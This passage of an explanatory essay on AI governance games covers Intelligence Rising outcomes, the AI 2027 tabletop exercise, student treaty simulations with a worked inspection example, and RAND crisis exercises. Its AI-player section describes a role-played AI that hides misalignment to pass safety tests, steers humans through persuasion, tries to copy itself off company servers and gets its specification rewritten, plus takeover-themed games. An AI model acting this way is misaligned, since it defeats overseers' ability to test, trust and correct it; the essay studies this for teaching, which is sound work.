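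The blocs became more formal as the stakes rose. Midway through a game, players often set up joint bodies, such as an industry group for AI safety. Later, the Chinese team tended to nationalise its company, while the American team tended to form a public-private partnership that let the company decide whether to deploy. This was partly because facilitators could demand an extra dice roll if the American team tried to nationalise.

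Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, came up regularly. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded it to seize the chip factories. This set American companies back a long way and, in some games, helped China once production resumed. The invasions slowed AI development but did not stop it.

### Safety in public and speed in private

Companies spent a good deal of time persuading governments, including the rival bloc's, that AI was dangerous and safety important, but then put most of their own researchers into making AI more capable. Axios quotes the game developers' summary that firms were "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". As radically transformative AI came within reach, companies hurried to fill gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

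Some of this was plain deception. In an example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing them. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

Many players came from groups that worry about AI risk, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety, though the facilitators could not always tell whether the player was sincere or only collecting soft power. The incentives in the rules, rather than cynicism, probably explain much of the other teams' neglect of safety. Capability research brings new resources and leads to victory. Safety research mostly matters once, when the facilitator checks whether the final system is safe, and every team also benefits if a rival's system is safe. A company that lets others do the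 safety work can therefore use its talent for something else.

Avin and colleagues observed that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced technology with everything they had, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. This earlier finding needs the same caution. In the later version, a team can choose safety research but has to assign all of its talent every turn, so constant activity in that version is weak evidence of what the players wanted.

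### Governments that fall behind

Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large parts of the workforce. Players also struggled to think of inventive regulation, which the facilitators take as a reason for real governments to consult outside experts early. A list of policies to choose from could help, and the 2023 policy tree may provide one, but the study doesn't include data on games that used it.

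Global stability typically fell from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, eight years into the imagined future. At that rate it would reach 0 in the sixth or seventh turn and everyone would lose, though most games end at roughly that point anyway. Stability fell because players left concerns unaddressed and because the United States and China made hostile moves against each other. Strong early action on safety did not always solve the problem, because in some games players then turned to other goals and never fully returned to safety.

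American elections took up much of the US team's time. In the turn before a vote, the players sometimes used both their actions to help the president or the president's party win. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements and tended to end badly. How badly depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and even American players found it hard to switch quickly from one party's outlook to the other's. Since most players came from Europe and North America and from circles concerned about AI, this pattern may reflect their opinions of Republicans as much as anything about the presidency itself.

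### How the games end

More than one team often developed radically transformative AI on the last turn, and the facilitator checked the safety of each system separately. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe, two systems are both safe 64% of the time, and three are all safe only 51% of the time. Several careful developers can therefore be more dangerous together than one developer who is somewhat less careful.

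In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader, usually by hacking and sometimes with troops, to stop it from deploying first. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly. The facilitators thought that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up an army, perhaps because teams could do it in secret and because players seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms.

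Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, when the facilitator secretly asked teams about compliance, there was usually at least one defector. The defector tended to be a team with a lot of research capacity, which had the most to gain.

This result is less discouraging for treaties than it sounds, because agreements can usually have at least one defector even when most teams keep most of their promises. If each of four teams complied 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would defect in 59% of agreements. The result also comes from a handful of games in which the facilitator secretly asked a question that offered defection as an easy option, so even players who would never have thought of cheating had to consider it.

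### Refusing to wait at the end, and pausing earlier

The study reports that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games. It also reports that games often went better when players paused development before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. Someone who has heard only one of these findings could wrongly conclude that players never slow down or that slowing down is a reliable solution.

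A team that has just finished its AI system has to choose whether to use something that could win the game immediately, usually with rivals close behind. A team gives up less by pausing several turns earlier, because nobody has a finished system yet, and the pause leaves time to complete the safety research and check it.

Suppose a team reaches the last turn with a system that has a 60% chance of being safe. If it deploys, it wins 60% of the time. If it waits, it gains nothing, because there are no more turns to improve the system, and a rival may deploy an unsafe one anyway. Now suppose all the teams had stopped two turns earlier and moved their researchers to safety, raising the chance to 90%. The same player could sensibly support that earlier pause and still refuse to wait on the last turn.

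The end of the session may explain part of the refusal to wait. A real company still exists after waiting six months, but a team that waits at the end of the evening goes home without having deployed. The pressure from rivals is more realistic, since a real company's competitors may also be about to deploy. These games don't show how much each pressure contributed, because the race and the session tended to finish together.

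The benefit of pausing early is also uncertain. The study doesn't include a count of the games with a pause or figures comparing them with the rest. Groups that agreed on a pause were probably more cooperative to begin with and might have reached a better ending without one. The rules also reward a pause directly, because finished safety research improves the final check. The facilitators describe such caution as perhaps less realistic than other play.

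A teacher could test how much the deadline matters by not telling players which turn is last. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also ended at an unpredictable point. If teams in Intelligence Rising still refused to wait, their refusal would be better evidence of pressure from rivals.

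## What changes when one of the players is the AI?

In Intelligence Rising, teams build AI, but it makes no moves of its own, and a dice roll at the end usually decides whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise in which someone plays the AI. That player has goals, makes plans and can lie to everyone else at the table. The exercise works as a scenario game, though the group calls it a tabletop exercise.

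*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the group's exercise now starts from a point in the scenario. A session that ends much as the scenario does is therefore poor evidence that the scenario is right.

### How a session runs

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. It takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. The scenario starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and runs its own copy.

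The designers chose this moment because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anything like a robust prediction. They think that before then, governments are unlikely to intervene heavily and companies are unlikely to have good enough security to keep China out. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures.

Local groups have adapted the exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028, when the leading company's new AI can do the work of a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a session takes three to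 four hours. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain.

The Montréal organisers ask players to do what their character would realistically do, given what it knows and wants. A player who represents the public, for example, only has to react believably and doesn't need a way to win. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team can win by getting far enough ahead.

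Volunteers in Munich made a faster version of the exercise with more personal roles. The Meetup listing, *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, describes ten-minute turns that each cover one month, and roles such as Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and the *New York Times*. The only preparation was to spend at least ten minutes on the AI 2027 website. A ten-minute turn is long enough to react to events, but probably too short for a government to negotiate a deal and work out how to verify it.

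Most of the AI Futures Project's own runs end with superintelligence being developed. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Sometimes governments do too little and power passes to the leading company. The setup explains part of this pattern, because players join when the race is nearly over, and the AI then improves at the pace the scenario forecasts unless somebody stops it.

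### An AI with hidden values

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session of about a dozen people and published his account in June 2025. Other players took the roles of the US president and chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Before making any plans, Adler rolled dice to find out what his character valued. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

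The roll reflects the AI 2027 team's view, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The first powerful AI might share human values, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Whoever sets the odds decides how often players face a hostile AI, so a run of bad rolls is not evidence of how likely misalignment is in reality.

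Unlike the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, this one comes at the start, and the AI's player keeps the result secret. The other players have to decide how far to trust a system that may be trying to look trustworthy. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives this kind of deception as a central reason the problem is hard. A capable AI that realises it is misaligned could hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot rely on noticing failures and fixing them one by one.

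Players learn less from a safety test when a misaligned AI can hide its misalignment. Suppose the players think there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI passes the company's safety tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned AI doesn't try to hide and passes only 20% of the time, a pass should lower the players' estimate to 17%. If it understands what the tests check for and passes 90% of the time, a pass should lower their estimate only to 49%.

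Something like this happened in one session. The person playing the AI drew an AI that strongly wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies mainly tested for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they never found the problem.

Rivalry between humans also has a different effect when someone plays the AI. In the same session, the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals, whereas in the payoff tables and in Intelligence Rising, rivalry is dangerous mainly because it makes developers less careful. Past a certain level of ability, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up, and those advisers could steer them. The AIs could in effect take over the world by persuasion quite early, before they were more persuasive than humans.

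Many developers write a specification, a document that describes how their AI should behave. An AI that follows its specification faithfully can still become dangerous by persuading the people who write it to change the text until it reflects the AI's own values. A dice roll for safety at the end of a game could not show players how this happens, because the humans involved believe throughout that they are in charge.

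Students could draw too strong a conclusion from a vivid betrayal. A player who draws the role of a self-preserving AI will scheme because the rules call for it. The session can show how a hidden goal might play out and which precautions would miss it, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would have that goal, because the designers supplied it.

### Two games with a cautious government

One participant compared two variants of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players, including the AI companies, the safety community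 and Europe, were supposed to act roughly as their real counterparts would.

The humans won the first game easily, because they managed to pause. The AIs won the second game easily.

The participant's explanation is based on what each side could expect without a deal. The United States was ahead, so without a pause it could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose. When the United States proposed a pause, China was therefore happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China wanted the pause but had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and not worried about takeover. China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on compute,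 but this did not solve the problem.

The room for a deal depends heavily on how much the American government fears AI takeover, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, and racing carries a 30% risk of takeover, which a deal would cut to 10%. Out of 100 points of possible benefit, racing is then worth 63 to the United States and 7 to China. Both do better with a deal that gives China between about 8% and 30% of the benefits. If the American government thinks the risk of takeover is zero, it values racing at 90 points and will give up at most 10% of the benefits. That leaves a range of only about 8% to 10%, and almost any drawback to pausing, such as the fear that China will cheat, would eliminate it. A China that refuses to accept American dominance would reject a share that small anyway.

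Kokotajlo thought China's players could have been bolder and pressed harder for a deal early on, though he agreed that their position was rough. The game began about nine months before superintelligence and each turn covered one to three months, so they had only three to nine turns to build a coalition, close the gap in compute and change American minds. Starting the game earlier might have helped China more than playing better.

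The two results are weak evidence about which governments could achieve a pause, because each variant was run only once. Even if humans and AIs were equally likely to win each variant, this pair of results would come up one time in four. The AI's values are also drawn at random, so the second group may have faced a more dangerous opponent. A class could make a fairer comparison by playing each variant at several tables, with the same AI values at every table.

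The first variant also started from an unlikely situation. It resembled Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan assumes America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally, even trying to thwart America when that benefits them. China agrees partly because it shares American worries about the speed of change, and partly because an enforced tie benefits the losing side.

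Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's designers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. A student who sees the humans win easily has therefore seen a better result than the designers would count on.

The second game also taught an unplanned lesson about compute. Missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan's factories then became more important, because each month's production was a larger share of what was left. If Taiwan makes 3% of the world's stock of compute in a month and strikes destroy 70% of that stock, its monthly output equals 10% of what remains. The participant pointed out that a new type of AI that needed different chips could have the same effect.

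### Playing something smarter than yourself

War game designers faced the problem of representing a more intelligent player before AI Futures did. Breaking Defense's *Simulating a Super Brain* (2019) discusses it in connection with the US Army War College. Designers can easily change the rules so that a plane flies farther or a tank is harder to destroy. Representing an AI that makes one side more intelligent is much harder, because its advantage is that it thinks of strategies no human would.

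Adler admits that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's. The gap grows during play because the character becomes more capable every round while the person playing it stays the same. Human players are therefore least convincing as the AI in the final turns, when the outcome is usually decided.

A facilitator can partly make up for the gap between the player's abilities and the AI's by judging the player's goal instead of the plan for reaching it. The player might say that the AI is trying to copy itself outside the company's servers, and the facilitator decides how likely a superhuman system would be to succeed. This lets the AI do things its player could not work out, but the facilitator has to guess the odds.

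Another approach is to have several people play one AI. Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*, announced a role-playing game in which all the players together are a misaligned AI and the game master plays the humans who try to stop it. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) provides the core rules and a short introductory scenario, whereas groups that want the AI Futures Project's own exercise have to fill in a form. Someone else has suggested letting an online audience play the AI, because a crowd could consider many more options than the people at the table. The crowd would also find plans faster, but it would still find only plans that humans can think of.

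These limitations suggest that real AI would be more dangerous than the AI in the game, but a game can also exaggerate the danger. The participant who compared the two variants doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise. A facilitator who has read that superhuman AI can talk people into anything may let the AI's player succeed with an argument that would not have convinced the other player. Persuasion strongly influenced the outcome of the second game, so one generous ruling about it could have changed the ending.

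Whoever plays the AI also needs to know what kind of AI it is. In an early Berkeley test of The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, three players formed a team called "The AI", and some of the players were unsure whether the team represented a conscious superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful AI system. The two call for different responses, since police can arrest criminals. A game designer who took part proposed that the AI's players start as spectators and gain powers as the companies train better models, and that the AI's exact abilities be kept private.

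A game can avoid asking a human to play something cleverer than a human by giving nobody the AI's role. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which rogue AI agents have launched a global cyberattack, and the players are senior US officials who have to work out what happened and advise the president. But the AI in this exercise cannot talk to the players or offer them a deal, and those abilities decided the second game.

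### One AI or thousands?

When one player speaks for all AI, every copy acts as if it wanted the same thing. An early proposal, *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, discussed having players represent a society of AIs instead. The Munich version had one AI role for o5, an imagined OpenAI model, and another for a decentralised "ecosystem" of AI agents. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a scenario about rivalry between AIs that opens with a four-way race.

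One reader of the comparison of the two variants objected that even a handful of AIs is far too few. The reader argued that an AI's goals come mostly from its system prompt, the standing instructions written by whoever runs it. Copies of one model with different instructions would then have different goals, so the world would contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with conflicting or unrelated aims.

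A few players can represent most of the world's AIs because compute is very unevenly distributed. In the second game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had nearly identical instructions and made up about 20% of all AIs at first, and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs with a common goal controlled roughly 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. This suggests that one to four AI players are enough, as long as the facilitator remembers that many minor AIs can still cause trouble or raise the alarm.

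This answer depends on the large groups sharing a goal, and in the game they did not always. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AIs' instructions. For part of the game, the public also had access to the most advanced AI. This made little difference to the ending, but the participant thought it could have mattered if there had been a pause.

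The number of AI players affects what the humans can try. With only one, the humans cannot ask one AI to check another's work or report its plans, so they may conclude that such checks are useless when the game did not offer them. With two AI players who have drawn different values, the humans can try these checks, and each AI player has to decide whether it is better off helping the humans or the other AI.

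## How can a class negotiate an AI treaty?

In a negotiation simulation, students deal only with one another, and nobody plays the AI. The hard part is finding wording that every delegation will sign and then follow.

Simuvaction on AI is a university programme that simulates a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, through which governments try to guide the responsible development of the technology. It brings together 20 to 40 students from different countries and subjects, who train for six to eight weeks, according to Emory Center for Ethics' *Simulation*. Some play government leaders and contact the embassy of the country they represent. Others play lobbyists or journalists, coached by real businesses and non-governmental organisations.

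The 2025 timetable in Emory Center for Ethics' *Simuvaction on AI* began with six weeks of online lectures. The teams then had about a month to choose a name and logo, research their role, meet a professional in the field and write a position paper. In April they met in Québec City for two days of negotiation exercises, then a one-day simulation. The teams had to decide what to recommend if implants and other AI devices created "AI-enhanced workers" while internet access and resources remained unequal. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Senegal and the International Telecommunication Union, according to Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI*, an account by the Québec research network that co-hosted the event.

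The 2026 edition in Versailles kept the same plan, with lectures from January, negotiation exercises on 23 and 24 March and the simulation on 25 March. Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI* also lists a seminar on 24 April, not in the 2025 timetable, for students to reflect on what they had learned. A month's delay gives students time to think, but they will have forgotten much of the bargaining by then, so a class that copies the idea should also hold a debrief on the day of the simulation.

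Long preparation does not guarantee that students understand the technology. Jurren de Groot, a master's student in AI, represented Brazil in an earlier edition, held in Atlanta, about healthcare. In Leiden University's *Students take on the role of world leaders* (2023), he said he would have liked more time on the technical side, even after six preparatory sessions. That is one student's opinion, but most students who negotiate AI rules know less about AI than he did.

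Simuvaction ends when the students adopt recommendations. Governments can ignore recommendations without breaking a promise, so the students don't have to decide whether to comply or how to detect cheating. Students negotiating a treaty need to make both decisions, and exercises in other subjects are better models for this.

### What to borrow from other treaty exercises

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California runs a semester-long simulation course on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which its members review every five years. Each student represents a country, and one student chairs the formal and informal sessions. In the institute's *Treaty Simulation Course Builds Negotiating Skills* (2025), William Potter, who created the course, says role-play is the best way he knows for students to "see with the eyes of others".

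An AI class could simulate a treaty review. Students would start with the finished text of an imaginary treaty and a list of complaints, and argue about who had complied in the five years since it took effect. This would probably teach more about compliance than another round of drafting.

The US Army War College takes a shorter exercise to universities around the country. 19FortyFive's *What Is the Future of the Arctic?* describes a weekend at the University of Kentucky in which eight teams negotiated how to govern the Arctic. All the teams received the same general briefing, and each also had private instructions with its government's interests and red lines, the points it could not concede. The designers often write scenarios that prevent an easy settlement, because they want students to find out why countries can't simply agree to solve a problem. Private instructions like these would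 be the most useful addition to an AI exercise, since they give students a reason to refuse a proposal.

Countries also disagree internally. In *Multilevel Bargaining and the Negotiation of a Regional Trade Agreement* (2017), Kerevel, Hultquist and Edwards describe a trade negotiation they built around such disagreements. Each of three invented countries has a government, a business group and a labour group. The groups first agree on a national list of demands, and then the countries negotiate. Finally, every student votes on whether their country should join, and a country without a majority in favour gets none of the benefits. Every four to six minutes the instructor rolls a 20-sided die for an outside shock, such as a strike, though about half the rolls change nothing.

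In an AI version, the three groups might be the government, the AI companies and the public. A negotiator who had promised inspections would have to persuade the companies whose data centres the inspectors would enter. This setup would suit the United States especially well, given how much American elections disrupt agreements in Intelligence Rising.

The closest model for a large class is a climate exercise that Amy Janzwood ran for 150 students at McGill University, described in the university's *Negotiating the future*. Groups represented more than 35 governments, fossil fuel companies, NGOs and media organisations. In two 80-minute classes, they wrote a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. They gave opening statements, drafted sections in committees, amended the text clause by clause and held a roll-call vote. Janzwood calls the first committee session "organized chaos" and the final amendments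 rushed, though she thinks real treaty-making is similar. Clause-by-clause amendment matters in an AI treaty exercise because it makes students commit to particular words.

A small class can also use software to play the missing roles. At Carleton University in Canada, a simulation of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines mixes human players with stakeholders played by the AI model Claude. Carleton University's *Professor enriches classroom negotiations using artificial intelligence* reports that all the students in the pilot felt it had improved their understanding of the treaty. Many also said that the AI players sped up the negotiation and made them adapt faster. The faster pace may not be an advantage when the aim is careful drafting.

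### What students have negotiated about AI

Most AI negotiations for students have been about principles. In early 2026, HagaMUN, a school Model United Nations in The Hague, put international AI regulation on the agenda of a simulated G20, the group of major economies. The briefing, *Developing international frameworks for AI regulation* (Walta, 2026), sets out positions that students can use directly. China supports global norms but insists on state sovereignty, the EU favours binding rules for high-risk systems, and the United States is wary of commitments that could limit its lead. The main topics are bias, privacy, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries.

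At Harvard's HNMUN conference, the committee in *Special Summit on Technology, 2036* had to decide whether highly autonomous AI systems should have rights or protections under international law. CIVICA's *Student AI Summit 2026* announces a two-day forum at Sciences Po in Paris in May 2026, where students from three European universities would represent companies, regulators and NGOs and write a joint paper on misinformation, bias and digital rights.

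These subjects make good debates, but they also make agreement easy, because almost any delegation can sign a sentence in favour of transparency. Students have much more to argue about when the treaty text contains a number or gives inspectors the right to enter a building.

### Real texts to work from

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a good example for teaching how negotiators limit a treaty's reach. It excludes national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each country can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or regulate them through other appropriate measures. Countries report on their progress to a conference of the parties, but no inspectors check the reports. Students could take one exemption and work out which governments would reject the treaty without it.

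A class can simulate the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the meeting, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. A delegation from a poorer country therefore has good reason to ask what it will receive in exchange for signing a safety treaty.

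The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the UN has so far authorised no others. In a briefing, the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, notes that the UN process is consultative and cannot set binding rules, and asks whether governments should consider a treaty. A class could use the outline in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) as a draft to amend. It proposes a shared framework for testing the most advanced models, including thresholds above which developers would have to disclose information.

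The American and Chinese statements after the September 2026 summit make a good short drafting exercise. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "in November 2026". A class can discuss whether the two governments agreed to the same thing, and whether both names would cover an incident involving ordinary software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

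A teacher can base the delegations' private instructions on an earlier round of talks that failed. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The teacher can recreate this by giving two delegations different ideas of what the meeting is for. Singer also suggests what each side should withhold when they compare safety tests, such as the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data.

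Some researchers have published complete draft treaties on advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, released one in 2025. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. Because the draft is a proposal by campaigners, it is a good text for a hostile delegation to amend.

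### A worked example with three blanks

The illustrative exercise below uses invented countries, scores and odds. Kerevel and colleagues also prefer invented countries, because students given a real one tend either to copy what it did or to feel that they don't know enough to speak for it. A teacher who wants students to learn real positions can use real countries instead.

There are five delegations, with two or three students in each:

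- Arden has the leading AI companies and makes the best chips.
- Borea is about a year behind and needs Arden's chips.
- Coralia has few AI companies but a large market and strict laws.
- Delmar rents data centres to companies from Arden and Borea.
- Estria has very little compute and wants more.

They receive a draft treaty with three blanks, and a short menu for each:

1. Each party will notify the others before it trains an AI system with more than ___ operations. (10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷)
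2. To check this, inspectors may ___. (read written reports, visit declared data centres, or visit any large data centre at two days' notice)
3. If inspectors find a breach, the other parties will ___. (issue a public statement, or suspend chip sales to the offender)

The compute used to train a model is usually measured in operations, or single calculations. The lowest figure on the menu, 10²⁵ operations, comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than that.

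The treaty is worth 4 points to every country that signs it. If there is no treaty, everyone gets 0. Arden and Borea each plan a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and either could keep its run secret. A country that does so gets a private bonus, and every other country loses 2 points. If inspectors expose the run, the other countries lose nothing and the offender loses its bonus. It also loses 3 points if the treaty suspends chip sales, or 1 point if the treaty only provides for a statement.

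Arden's private instructions might read:

> Your companies lead the world, and you want to keep that lead and avoid an accident abroad. You would like a notification level of 10²⁷, which your next training run will not reach. Inspectors may count chips and read electricity records, but they must never see a company's code. You may offer Borea more chips, but you lose 1 point if you do. Keeping your next run secret is worth 1 point.

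Borea's might read:

> You want to catch up with Arden. You have an undeclared data centre on a military base, and you may accept inspections there only if Arden sells you more chips. Getting those chips is worth 2 points to you, and keeping your next run secret is worth 3.

The other delegations have simpler aims. Coralia wants the notification level to match its own law, Delmar does not want inspectors to scare away customers, and Estria wants a promise of access to compute. The exercise then fits into two sessions of 90 minutes:

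1. In the first session, the facilitator explains the rules (10 minutes) and delegations read their instructions and plan (15 minutes). Each gives a two-minute opening statement (10 minutes in all). They bargain in private (40 minutes) and then present written proposals for the blanks (15 minutes).
2. The second session opens with an inject, such as a satellite photograph of a new building in Borea, and time to react (10 minutes). Delegations amend the text clause by clause and vote (30 minutes). The treaty passes if Arden, Borea and at least two others sign.
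3. Each delegation secretly writes "comply" or "cheat" on a slip of paper (5 minutes). All five hand one in, so nobody can tell who had a real choice.
4. The facilitator rolls one six-sided die for each cheat and announces only the breaches that inspectors found (10 minutes).
5. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals the slips and private instructions, and the class works out what a different treaty would have done (35 minutes).

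If the class chooses 10²⁶ operations and the suspension of chip sales, the inspection clause determines whether Arden and Borea would gain or lose points by cheating. The table shows the average gain or loss for each, compared with complying.

| What inspectors may do | Rolls that expose a cheat | Arden | Borea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read written reports | 6 | +0.33 | +2 |
| Visit declared data centres | 5 or 6 | −0.33 | +1 |
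| Visit any large data centre at two days' notice | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | −1.67 | −1 |

If inspectors visit declared data centres, for example, Borea has a two-in-three chance of gaining 3 points by cheating and a one-in-three chance of losing 3, an average gain of 1 point. The logic is the same as in the earlier table of two developers, but Arden complies if inspectors catch at least one cheat in four, while Borea complies only if they catch at least half.

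The middle clause, which allows visits to declared sites, needs the most attention. If only Borea cheats, it averages 5 points and every other country averages 2.67, whereas everyone gets 4 when inspectors can visit any large data centre. Borea's best move is therefore to argue for the middle clause, which will sound generous to anyone who has not calculated the scores.

Arden can change Borea's mind by offering it chips if it accepts the strictest clause. Borea would then score 6 points and Arden 3, both more than under the middle clause. This resembles the "chips for safety" bargain that Singer thinks the United States should reject. More chips today could make Borea's next secret run bigger, an obvious objection that the scores leave out and a good debrief would raise.

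The other two blanks can make a strong inspection clause ineffective. If the penalty is only a public statement, cheating is worth 0.33 points to Borea even when inspectors can go anywhere. If the notification level is 10²⁷, both countries can keep their runs secret without breaking the treaty. Coralia, Delmar and Estria then get 0 points each, the same as if nobody had signed.

A class sees only one roll of the die. If Borea cheats under the middle clause, it gets caught one time in three, and students who see it caught may decide that the clause works. The facilitator can correct this in the debrief by rolling ten times for the same cheat under each of the three clauses. Students also may not base their decisions on the numbers. If a Borea team complies because its members like the Arden team, the class should discuss whether a government would do the same.

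### Do classes agree too easily?

Critics often object that students in treaty simulations reach agreements real governments would not. Students lose nothing by making a concession, they usually want to finish by the end of the session, and they will see one another in class the next week. They may also believe in the cause, as the MIT students at the mock climate summit did.

The organisers can add to the pressure to agree. Simuvaction's students are asked to adopt recommendations that reflect everyone's interests, and they can win an internship with one of the programme's partners. In 2026 a sponsor who gave 5,000 euros or dollars could send up to two people to play on the main day, and one who gave 10,000 could send three. A student has little reason to block an agreement in front of a possible employer. But the 2025 awards included one for embracing a role, which a stubborn delegation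 could win.

Real governments also agree easily when the text is vague. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The summit did produce the dialogue and the incident channel, which commit neither side to any limit on AI. A class can quite realistically agree on a dialogue in an hour, but probably not on surprise inspections of military bases.

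The blanks in the worked example address part of the problem, because students cannot settle a disagreement over a number by choosing a vaguer adjective. Red lines also help, provided they conflict. In the example, Borea cannot accept full inspections without chips, so goodwill alone will not produce the strictest treaty.

Grading matters at least as much. If students think a signed treaty earns a better mark, they will sign one. Janzwood did not grade the negotiation itself. Her students' marks came from a group position paper, an individual reflection and a self- and peer assessment, together worth 15% of the course grade. Kerevel and colleagues tell students to get the most they can for their own group, even if that prevents an agreement. A ratification vote then gives the business and labour groups a chance to reject the agreement their negotiators reached.

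A class can also test the treaty after the vote. The Bath Spa University simulation on the ITU programme checks whether a clause holds when players try to exploit it and alliances break up. In a simple paper version, two groups negotiate separately, swap treaties and spend 20 minutes looking for ways to break the other group's rules without getting caught. They may find, for example, that a quickly agreed treaty lets inspectors visit only buildings that their owners have declared.

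A teacher can also make the private instructions too restrictive. If no treaty could satisfy enough delegations to pass, the class will fail however well it negotiates, and students may blame AI treaties in general rather than the instructions. Before the first session, the teacher should check that at least one combination of terms could pass, then show it to the class in the debrief. A large class can play at several tables with the same roles but different red lines. If one table signs and another doesn't, students can compare their instructions to find which red line made the difference.

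## What happens in a crisis exercise about AI?

In a crisis exercise, students have an hour or so to advise a president or prime minister on an emergency that nobody in the room fully understands. Unlike in a treaty negotiation, where students can spend most of a class on one clause, there is usually no text to sign and no way to win. RAND has published the most detailed accounts of crisis exercises. According to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND researchers have run hundreds of them for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners.

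### The "Day After" method

RAND first used the method to study nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises with more than 200 officials, officers, congressional staff, journalists and analysts. Teams of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the US president and wrote a memo at each of three steps. On "The Day Of", a crisis upset the nuclear balance, and on "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The teams then went back months or years to "The Day Before" and considered which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied the method to attacks on information systems.

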